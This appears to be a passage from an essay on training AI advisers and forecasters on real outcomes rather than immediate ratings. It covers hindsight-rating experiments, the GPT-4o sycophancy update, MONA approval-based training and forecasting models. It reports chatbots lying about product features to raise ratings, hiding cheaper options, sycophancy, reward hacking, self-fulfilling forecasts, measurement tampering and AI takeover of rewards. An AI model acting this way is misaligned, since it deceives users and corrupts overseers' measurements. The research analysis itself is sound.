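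One remedy is to choose the recommendations jointly. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tested this in France with about 800,000 job seekers. Their algorithm spread its recommendations over 40,000 workplaces, so that no workplace would get many more applicants than it could hire. Emails with these recommendations raised the rate of finding short-term contracts by 1%. The effect was small partly because few people followed the advice. About 7% applied to the recommended firms, one percentage point more than without the emails. Only about one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job, so a model trained on hires would rarely get a reward.

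Other trials have had mixed results. In *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) found that recommendations tended to help in a trial with just over 1,250 people. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues followed 212,277 people in France for 18 months after encouraging some of them to use an advice website. They found no effect on how long people spent looking for work, how widely they searched or how they felt.

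University places are limited, so one student's choice can change what is open to another. Kirkebøen and colleagues simulated adding 100 places in science. The students who moved into science gained about $19,400 a year in total, and those who took the places they left gained about $46,000. A reward based only on the advised student's earnings would leave out most of the total gain.

### Changing aims and changing labour markets

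Even with earnings records for every career, corrected for selection and displacement, a developer would still have to decide whether earnings were what the person wanted. In Norway, people who preferred humanities earned less on average than they would have in their next-best field. Many of them may have cared more about the subject than the money, and a model rewarded for earnings would have advised them against the humanities.

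Their aims may also have changed. The rankings record what people wanted when they applied, at an average age of about 21. Someone who wants to study literature at 21 may want a bigger house at 35, and advice that served her well at one age may look like a mistake at the other. Surveys could record what she wants at both ages, but they can't establish which aims the advice should serve. Her satisfaction at 35 doesn't settle this either, because her career may have shaped what she values. She might have been just as satisfied as an engineer who had come to care about engineering. Developers therefore have to choose whether to score advice by the aims a person had when she asked or by her later ones.

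Labour markets also change during the wait. The Norwegian results show what each field paid between 2006 and 2012. *High School Majors and Future Earnings* also uses admission cut-offs and follows Swedish students for decades, but those students chose their majors between 1977 and 1991. The cut-offs make the comparison between fields fair for that period, but it is still out of date. Predicting long-run employment from early results, as economists did in California, shortens the wait, but the predictions still rely on data from earlier careers.

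Developers could use data from recent graduates only, but they would see just the first few years of each career, which favours fields where pay starts high over those where it rises later. Advice that many people follow can also change the result it was based on. If a model persuades thousands of students to choose science because it paid well in 2010, they will all look for science jobs at about the same time, and the pay may fall.

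## Ratings given before and after the result is known

Career advice can take years to show results, but a user can rate it as soon as the conversation ends. Her rating is then partly a forecast, based on expectations that the adviser has just shaped. A rater gives a *hindsight rating* after seeing the real or simulated result of the advice. In tests with shopping advice, training on hindsight ratings worked far better than training on immediate ones. It is less clear that hindsight ratings would help with career or health advice, where someone would have to wait for the result or simulate many years.

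### How an adviser can raise its own rating

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a set 0. The cheapest set has no listed resolution, and there is a 30% chance that it is 8K. If the chatbot tells her this, she expects 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 from buying it, so she leaves without a set and gives a middling rating. If the chatbot instead tells her that the set is 8K, and she is 95% sure that this is true, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so she buys it and gives a high rating. The lie leaves her 0.4 worse off on average than the truth would, and training on her rating would reinforce it.

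Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out the difference between the two kinds of rating. In simplified form:

rating before the result = Σ b(result | conversation) × U(result)

rating after the result = U(what happened)

U is how much a result is worth to the user, and b is the probability she assigns to each result after the conversation. The adviser can raise the rating given before the result is known just by changing b. To raise the rating given afterward, it has to change what happens, usually by helping her choose better, or tamper with how people measure the result.

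### Training a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each customer could choose among three products, and only the chatbot could see the full table of product features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It questioned the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop that had given better service. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In the hindsight version, the simulated customer compared the shops only after finding out whether its purchase met its need.

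The researchers also scored each purchase themselves. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's need scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution, and two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scored 1, and buying the other scored 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

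With ordinary RLHF on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B's ratings rose almost to the maximum while the customers' average score fell to −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their need. Customers would have done better on average if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, the average score was +0.18, and satisfaction stayed high. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

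In the television example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot had the table, which gave no resolution for that set. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a $1,438 set. Immediate ratings also did more damage when the training method let the model try new answers and get rewards for them than when it learned from a fixed set of comparisons. We would expect this if the model was finding better ways to mislead customers.

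### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, gave each a shopping task, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot trained on one of the two kinds of rating. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot a second time, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

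| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on immediate ratings. People rated the two chatbots about the same (the difference of 0.05 is well within chance), but one of them left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

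The participants had less at stake than real shoppers. Liang and colleagues told them what they needed, the answers came from a prepared set, and the task took about five minutes. But the researchers measured whether each purchase met the requirement, so the result doesn't depend only on opinion.

The evidence that the simulated customers behaved like people is weaker. In a separate study, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. But even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, all ten would match about one time in twenty.

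Training on shopping also changed how the models answered other questions. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, training on hindsight ratings gave better results than training on immediate ratings for both models and both training methods. These results suggest the models learned something general about giving accurate answers. The training data contained only products and their features, so the results don't show that hindsight taught the models facts that people get wrong.

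### Seeing only the result of the choice made

Hindsight ratings still missed a mistake that cost customers money. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A and Option B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only Option A and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable, so the result gave the customer no reason to complain. The researchers scored the purchase at 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way of knowing this.

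Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight*, because the customer learns only about the product it bought. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the customer learns about all the products. This is easy to arrange in an invented shop, but for most advice it would mean revealing what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

An adviser can also exploit a rater's incomplete view of the past. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses raters who observe only part of what an AI system did. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, takes extra steps to make a good impression, or does both. Showing raters a result is therefore most useful when it reveals what the adviser might otherwise hide.

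### The GPT-4o update

Something like the shopping result happened in ChatGPT, a product with many real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

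OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reaction, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

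The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will look better on these measures.

This fits Liang and colleagues' argument but isn't a clean test of it, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of users and how it took in recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward.

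OpenAI could correct the problem within days because flattery is visible in the text. If an update had made career advice slightly worse without changing its tone, users and testers would have had little reason to notice. Such unnoticed errors matter more as people rely on chatbots for this kind of advice, and OpenAI said far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

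In its first statement on the episode, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users can see the results of the advice for themselves, but it would help less when a user is happy with a poor decision because she never found out about a better one.

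### When the simulator is wrong

Waiting for real results would bring back the feedback lag, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. Their simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the adviser can influence what the user decides but not what the simulator predicts will follow from that decision. They argue that the adviser therefore has nothing to gain by misleading the user, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

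Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest advice always leads to a suitable purchase, which scores 1, and a lie always leads to an unsuitable one, which scores −1. If the simulator reports the wrong result 20% of the time, honest advice scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the lie scores −0.6. The errors shrink the gap from 2 to 1.2, but honesty still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%. In the real experiments, a weaker simulator also gave a positive average score, +0.12 compared with +0.18 for the stronger one.

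But this works only if the simulator's mistakes are about equally common for all kinds of advice. If it is consistently too optimistic about one kind, training will favour that kind, even though the adviser never influenced the simulator. Suppose ten pieces of advice are equally good, and the simulator's errors in rating them follow a bell curve centred on zero. The top-rated one will be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The same thing happens when investors pick the adviser with the best record out of many. Simulating each piece of advice more often removes random errors, but not errors that are the same every time.

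### Simulating years instead of minutes

The shopping simulator's task was easy because the answer was nearly always in the table. A simulator of medical or career decisions would have to predict things that nobody has written down, and if it is a language model, its predictions come from the same human text as the advice.

Suppose someone in 2005 had trained an adviser on simulated infants, using a simulator that had learned from the medical literature of the time. The simulator would probably have predicted more peanut allergies among infants who ate peanut early. If it had predicted the two allergy rates that the LEAP trial later found, but with the groups swapped, avoiding peanut would have earned the higher average reward. The adviser would then have learned to recommend avoidance from what looked like outcome data.

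In this case, hindsight ratings would have been no better than ordinary ones at correcting the raters' mistake, because the simulator contained the same mistake. They would still have removed the reward for flattery and false promises. A good simulator might also contain more knowledge than any one rater has, since it could draw on the whole literature. But neither advantage helps when the whole literature is wrong, and correcting such errors is the main reason for training on outcomes.

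Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees further into the future makes choices closer to those of someone who has seen all of it. If each year counts γ times as much as the year before, then a rater who has seen n years of results has yet to see at most γⁿ of the possible difference between two pieces of advice. With γ = 0.9, that is 90% after one year, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. So a short simulation is enough to rate advice about a television, but rating career advice takes a simulation of decades. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation, which have more time to build up when the simulation is longer.

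Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated processes with many stages. They also expect the method to improve as AI systems get better at predicting the world. That expectation seems right if the systems learn from results, but not if they only get better at reproducing expert opinion.

Building the simulator from trials and good records would be more promising. For a student choosing between teaching and engineering, it could draw her future earnings from the Norwegian admission data, which account for her next-best option. The simulated result would then contain information that the raters didn't have. It would also share the weaknesses of those estimates, including their age.

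### Good decisions with bad luck

Even accurate results can mislead the people who see them. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result was no evidence of how well that person had thought. They still showed *outcome bias*, giving better ratings when the decision had turned out well.

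The first study had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and a plan published in advance. Outcomes again affected the ratings.

For training, outcome bias is partly noise. If a good operation kills 5% of patients and the alternative kills 20%, raters will unfairly mark down surgeons who chose the good operation when their patients die. But they will mark down surgeons who chose the alternative more often, so over many cases the better decision still gets the better average rating.

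Rating advice after the result is known does more harm when a choice usually turns out slightly worse but prevents a rare disaster. Suppose subsidised flood insurance costs $1,000 a year and covers a 1% chance of losing $200,000. Going without it costs $2,000 a year on average, so the insurance is a good buy. But after a year, 99 out of 100 people would have been better off without it. If raters see one result for each piece of advice and prefer whichever turned out better, they will choose "don't insure" 99% of the time. The usual RLHF formula turns that into a score gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. With β = 1, a model that started out recommending insurance half the time would end up recommending it 1% of the time.

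Basing the reward on the amount of money lost instead of the rater's preference would solve this if there were enough cases to include some floods. Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real results because it can replay the same decision a thousand times. A rater who sees ten floods in a thousand simulated years can judge the policy as a whole. The simulator would still need to simulate floods at about the right frequency.

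Developers can't just tell raters to ignore results, either. Baron and Hershey's students knew everything that the decision maker knew, but people who rate an AI's advice often don't, and then a bad result is fair evidence of bad advice. A paediatrician who read the LEAP results should have thought less of advice to avoid peanuts. Developers can instead collect one rating before the result and another after it, as Liang and colleagues did. In their study, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by 1.09 points, while the other chatbot's hardly changed. A large average fall over many users is a sign that an adviser is raising false hopes, since good and bad luck should roughly cancel out if users had realistic expectations.

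### Rewarding results or approving steps

Some researchers think developers shouldn't train AI systems on distant results, even if they could measure those results perfectly. They worry about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers didn't want. A system that takes many steps before it gets a reward may learn a sequence of actions that works for reasons nobody can follow.

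*MONA* (2025) proposes an alternative, whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An *overseer*, who supervises the training, judges how much each step improves the prospects for the future. The score of an action a in situation s is

score(s, a) = immediate reward + overseer's approval

and training adjusts each step using only that step's score. The AI Clinician's training for sepsis had a similar sum, but its second part was the value of the patient's next state, which came from what later happened to patients. In MONA, it comes from the overseer's judgement. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

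Suppose an assistant that advises a shop owner every month can recommend an odd supply contract in January that costs $1,000 immediately and brings in $10,000 in June. Training on the year's profit would give the contract a score of $9,000. Under MONA, an overseer who saw no point in the contract would give it no approval, so its score would be −$1,000 and the assistant would learn not to recommend it. The owner would be better off without the contract if the June profit came from hiding costs until the following year, but she would miss out on $9,000 if it came from a real saving that the overseer hadn't foreseen.

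Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement applies to the second case, because approval is limited by what people can foresee. But approval can also block bad advice. Some of the policies learned from the sepsis records recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because of flaws in the data, and any intensive-care doctor would have refused to approve that.

Approval also leaves single-step reward hacking in place. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off. Its method reduces hacking over many steps, and developers still have to deal with hacking in a single step, which the paper describes as easier to address. The shopping chatbot's lies were single-step hacking. A persuasive answer can raise the hopes of an overseer who is deciding whether to approve it, just as it raised the customers'. Developers could combine the two methods by showing the overseer a simulated result before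 asking for approval. The result would then inform the overseer's judgement of the step without directly rewarding any long sequence of actions.

Outcomes can also reach the overseer through published research. After the LEAP trial was published, a paediatrician could read it, judge whether its results made sense, and start approving advice to give infants peanut early. A system trained on her approval would then learn the new advice. This is slower than training on the outcomes themselves, and the system would miss any discovery she couldn't be persuaded to accept.

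That delay may matter little for advice whose results are late and noisy. LEAP took years to produce its 640 results, so a few more months of human review would have changed little. Online platforms get thousands of results every week, so human review would slow learning much more there. A wrong lesson would also spread faster on a platform, but its operators could find and reverse it sooner than doctors could reverse a decade of advice to parents.

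## Forecasting models trained on events that have resolved

The LEAP investigators had to wait for their infants to turn five. Developers can sometimes avoid such a wait by using results that already exist but the model hasn't seen. A language model's training text stops at a *cut-off* date, often months before anyone uses the model. A developer can ask it about an event from those months, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in June, and reward it at once because the developer already knows the answer. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about one model trained this way, predicting future events would mean waiting weeks or more for useful feedback.

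Unlike the simulated purchases in the shopping tests, these events really happened, so they can contradict what everyone believed beforehand.

### Scoring a probability

The model answers with a probability, and developers usually score it with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The reward is the negative of the score.

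Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the true probability is q, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so an honest forecast gets the best average reward. The second part comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. But the overconfident 90% forecast still scores better than the honest one on 70% of events, so a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, just as one year's return is weak evidence of an investment adviser's.

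Some developers use the *log score* instead, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. A 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong loses 6.9 points, compared with at most 1 under the Brier score. This may be why training was steadier with the Brier score in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 report by the forecasting company Mantic.

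### Three systems

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events, and about 100,000 more that a language model generated. Typical questions asked whether Apple would launch a phone on a certain day or whether Southampton would win a match. For each Polymarket question, the researchers picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

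*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and only 5,120 questions, all generated from news articles. The questions were about events a few days to several weeks ahead. A separate model determined the outcomes from later news without access to the forecasts, so the forecasting model couldn't influence its decisions.

| Model and test | Brier score before training | After training | Comparison |
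|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1, 0.202; market price, 0.151 |
| 32 billion parameters, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained model seven times larger, 0.211 |
| 32 billion parameters, 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | Same larger model, 0.226 |

Both models also became better *calibrated*, which means events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the forecast probability and how often events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10.

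*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits only a day for outcomes. At eight each evening, it releases 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores every search and answer. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

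Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same new set of questions, and the forecasts generally improved with more days of training. On a second test with several question formats, two models' scores rose from 13.6 to 34.5 and from 0 to 43.7 out of 100, while the best model's score fell from 55.0 to 52.1. This second test is weak evidence about forecasting because it covered relatively easy questions from a single day, and the model that initially scored 0 had mostly failed to put its answers in the required format.

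### Why confident wrong answers must cost more

All three systems reduce noise by comparing several forecasts of the same event. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward (or a similar baseline) from each forecast's reward, so a surprising event doesn't penalise every forecast. The usual algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can teach a forecaster to be overconfident.

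Suppose events of some kind happen 80% of the time, and half of the model's forecasts are 80% and half are 90%. When the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.03. When it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.17. On average, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.01, so training correctly favours 80%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gains and the large losses the same size. Training then favours the 90% forecast, because it scores better four times out of five. The raters who judged flood insurance by a single year made the same mistake, because they counted how often a choice turned out better and ignored by how much.

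When Turtel and colleagues used the standard algorithm, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish until they added penalties for both.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to questions with more than two possible answers. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's most probable answer was correct. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

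### Keeping the answer out of the question

Training on past events fails if the model can find out what happened, as some trading models could in tests on old prices. The first safeguard is to use events from after the model's training cut-off. Ye and colleagues were stricter and used only events from after the model's public release, which is safer because outsiders can check a release date more easily than a cut-off.

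The news articles a developer gives a model can also reveal the outcome, because search engines sometimes get an article's date wrong. Turtel and colleagues had another model flag test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date, and dropped those questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) used only articles from at least a month before the event resolved. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave some models access to Wikipedia's revision history, where every version of an article has a date.

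The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, and one of them asks whether a minister will resign by December. Because the question resolved early, she must have resigned. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test to questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they were collected. They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because repeating a question can let the model memorize the result.

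Mantic was less strict about dates. It trained on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 but tested on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. Some training questions came with news from after the test events, so the model may have picked up hints about how those events turned out.

Live questions avoid nearly all of these problems, but some questions are lost even when the wait is only one day. On average, 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no answer available on the scheduled evening, and 20% still had none a day later. Han and colleagues discarded the unanswered questions. Government statistics are among the results that often arrive late, so the model had less training on them than on events with prompt results.

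### What the models learned

Part of the improvement may come from learning how often such questions resolve "yes". If 20% of them do, a forecaster who always answers 20% gets a Brier score of 0.16 without knowing anything about the events. That is better than the trained 32-billion-parameter model's 0.179 on Metaculus. The model's test questions may have resolved "yes" more often, which would make 0.179 more impressive, so developers should also report the score from always guessing the average "yes" rate.

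Mantic compared its model's forecasts with a simple base rate. On its scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Forecasting the previous tournament's "yes" rate of 18.8% for every question scored 22.3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b beat that both before training, with 38.6, and after it, with 45.8, which was about the same as the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training raised the model's score by only about 3 points.

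Newer systems also train the model to search for evidence. In Ye and colleagues' system, the model searches for news and forecasts each event on several dates, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks. Questions with several possible answers use a version of the Brier score with a wider range, and on these the score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer an equal chance scored 0.771. The extra forecasts help, but forecasts of the same event aren't independent evidence because they all depend on one result.

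In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) found that their model's searches fell from 3.8 per forecast to 2.25 after training. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). If these are Brier scores, the usual measure for yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both.

The comparison with the betting market is more relevant to correcting shared beliefs. The market's prices were clearly more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts, but the forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. When Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on all the test questions, the model made $52 on $433 of purchases. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. When traders were confident, the model did no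 better than chance by betting against them. This is evidence that training on outcomes helps where traders are unsure, but not that it finds mistakes they are confident about. The 1,265 test questions probably included few such mistakes.

Developers could instead reward a model for matching the market price, which is available immediately and much less noisy than a single result. But the price is a proxy based on human judgement, so a model trained only to match it would copy the crowd's mistakes. The training would not reward the model for improving on the crowd's forecast, even where the crowd is unsure.

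### Why ten-year questions are different

If a model's training text ends in December 2025, developers who train it in October 2026 can use only questions that resolved within those ten months. In a comment on Arun's post on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggests starting from text that ends around 2022, which would allow forecasts a few years ahead. Ten-year forecasts would require text that ends in 2016.

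Even if developers wrote thousands of questions about the decade after 2016, the answers would contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they would all depend on the same pandemic, rise in inflation and spread of language models. An adviser's fifty recommendations of technology companies have the same problem. Adding the previous decade would require a model that knew nothing after 2006, and adding the one before that would require a model that knew nothing after 1996, when far less text was online.

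The lessons might also be out of date. Like the old earnings records used to study career choices, they would describe a different labour market from the one a student faces now. Developers can't solve this by using questions with distant deadlines that have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve early as "yes" but usually not as "no", so training on the resolved ones would teach the model to overestimate how often unlikely things happen.

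Before long-range forecasts resolve, researchers can check whether they are consistent with one another. For example, the chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on short-range events reduced contradictions in forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15% on one overall measure and 4% on another. But the model got worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and these violations rose by 46% and 37%. Consistency is a weak proxy for accuracy, because forecasts based on the same mistaken belief can be consistent.

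### Scoring each forecast against the next

Arun proposes *recursive forecasting* to reward long-range forecasts early. The model forecasts the same event at regular intervals. Each forecast's score depends on how close it is to the next one, except for the last forecast, whose score depends on the real result.

The method resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, which uses this update:

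V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate in situation s, and V(s′) is the estimate in the next situation. The reward r is zero until the end, α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and γ is the discount, as in the AI Clinician's training for sepsis.

Suppose the question is whether a new railway will open within three years, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The model forecasts 50% at the start, 60% after a year and 80% after two years, and then the railway opens.

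| Time of forecast | Forecast | Target | Updated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% (next forecast) | 55% |
| After one year | 60% | 80% (next forecast) | 70% |
| After two years | 80% | 100% (real result) | 90% |

The first forecast gets feedback after one year instead of three. The model would forecast the updated figures in similar situations in future. If a second railway followed the same course, its updates would raise the first figure from 55% to 62.5%, so the earliest forecasts would gradually reflect the fact that railways like this do open.

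Arun mainly wants to get honest answers from a capable model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Such a model has no reason to be accurate about an event three years away, and might give whatever answer looks good now. If its reward depends on next month's forecast, which will be rewarded in the same way, its best strategy at every step is to forecast the real result. This works only if the model believes the developer will score it as promised. Arun argues this from incentives and doesn't test it in an experiment.

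A bias at each step can add up along the chain. Suppose a model is biased toward optimism and acts as if it gets a bonus of c × p on top of its Brier reward, where p is its forecast. The forecast that maximizes this total is c/2 higher than the next forecast it expects. If c is 0.04, each forecast is 2 percentage points higher than the one it expects to follow. Over twelve monthly forecasts, the bias adds up to 24 points, so an event with a 50% chance gets a first forecast of 74%. With the log score, such a bias would grow exponentially.

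Arun points out that training can correct this, because each forecast would be visibly higher than the next. If forecasts normally move by about 10 points a month, around 100 independent questions would reveal a steady 2-point error. A mistake that every forecast shares is much harder to detect. If a model had forecast each year from 2000 that avoiding peanuts would prevent allergy, it would have earned high rewards for about fifteen years, until the LEAP results came out, because each forecast would have matched the next almost perfectly. Recursive forecasting gives early feedback about news that arrives along the way, but it can't correct a shared belief until new evidence contradicts it.

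### Forecasts that change the result

A forecaster can also get a good score by making its forecast come true. Arun gives the example of a published election forecast that affects how people vote. For another example, suppose a bank fails half the time if the model forecasts a 50% chance of failure. If the model forecasts 99%, depositors panic and the bank fails 99% of the time. The first forecast has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second about 0.01, so training would favour the second, even though it makes the bank more likely to fail.

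Live training could reward a model for influencing the events it predicts if people read its forecasts before those events happen. Training on past events can't, because the results are already fixed. Developers could keep live forecasts secret until the event resolves. They could also ask the model what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but they can rarely observe that outcome. The problem gets worse if the AI can act between forecasts. An assistant that predicts a user will fail a course could discourage her from studying and then be rewarded for accuracy.

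*Measurement tampering* means changing the measurement that determines the reward instead of the thing it is supposed to measure. Arun compares it to a robber who steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. An assistant that forecasts a patient's blood pressure and also keeps her records could enter its prediction as the reading. If the measurement is a poor proxy, the model can score well without altering any records by recommending whatever improves the measurement.

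Arun also considers forecasts about AI systems taking control from people. If a model predicts that those systems will control its rewards afterwards, it might forecast whatever they would reward. Recursive forecasting is therefore most useful for events that will resolve while developers still control the rewards. The method is also fragile if developers use the forecasts to train another AI, because that AI would have an incentive to tamper with the measurements.

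### A good forecast can be bad advice

Even a forecaster with none of these problems can give bad advice, because a choice may not cause the outcome that usually follows it. Most married people who hire a divorce lawyer get divorced. A model can predict this correctly, but it would be a mistake to tell a couple that they can save their marriage by avoiding lawyers.

Confounding causes the same problem in the invented drug records from the first section. A model could correctly forecast more deaths among treated patients and earn a good Brier score, even though the drug saves lives. The Brier score measures how closely a forecast matched what happened after the choice a person made, but advice also depends on what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

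Randomised experiments provide information about what a choice causes, but a model can fail to learn from them when its training data also contains ordinary records. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained tiny language models on invented worlds in which confounding could reverse the apparent direction of an effect. A model trained on experimental evidence without ordinary records scored 0.74 on a measure of how much it learned from that evidence, where 0 means nothing. When the training data also contained ordinary records, the score was −0.06. On a separate set of causal questions, both models still tended to answer that effects were positive. Larger models may do better, but developers shouldn't assume that a model will learn which evidence to rely on.

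### Predicting the results of experiments

A more direct approach is to ask a model what a randomised experiment will find. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. In such experiments, researchers compare the answers of groups shown, for example, different messages. GPT-4 simulated each group's answers, and the team took the difference between the group averages as its prediction. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters. A later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

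A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, since predictions that are all three times too large can still correlate perfectly with the results. The experiments also measured survey answers, which are easier to predict from text than what people earn years later.

Training on past experiments can make simulated answers more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it hadn't seen became 36% better aligned with people's actual answers. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realism doesn't prove causal accuracy. Suppose people in the control group give a policy an average rating of 60, and people who read an argument for it give it 62. A model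 that predicts 61 for both groups is off by only one point for each but misses the effect, while a model that predicts 50 and 52 is off by ten points for each but gets the effect right.

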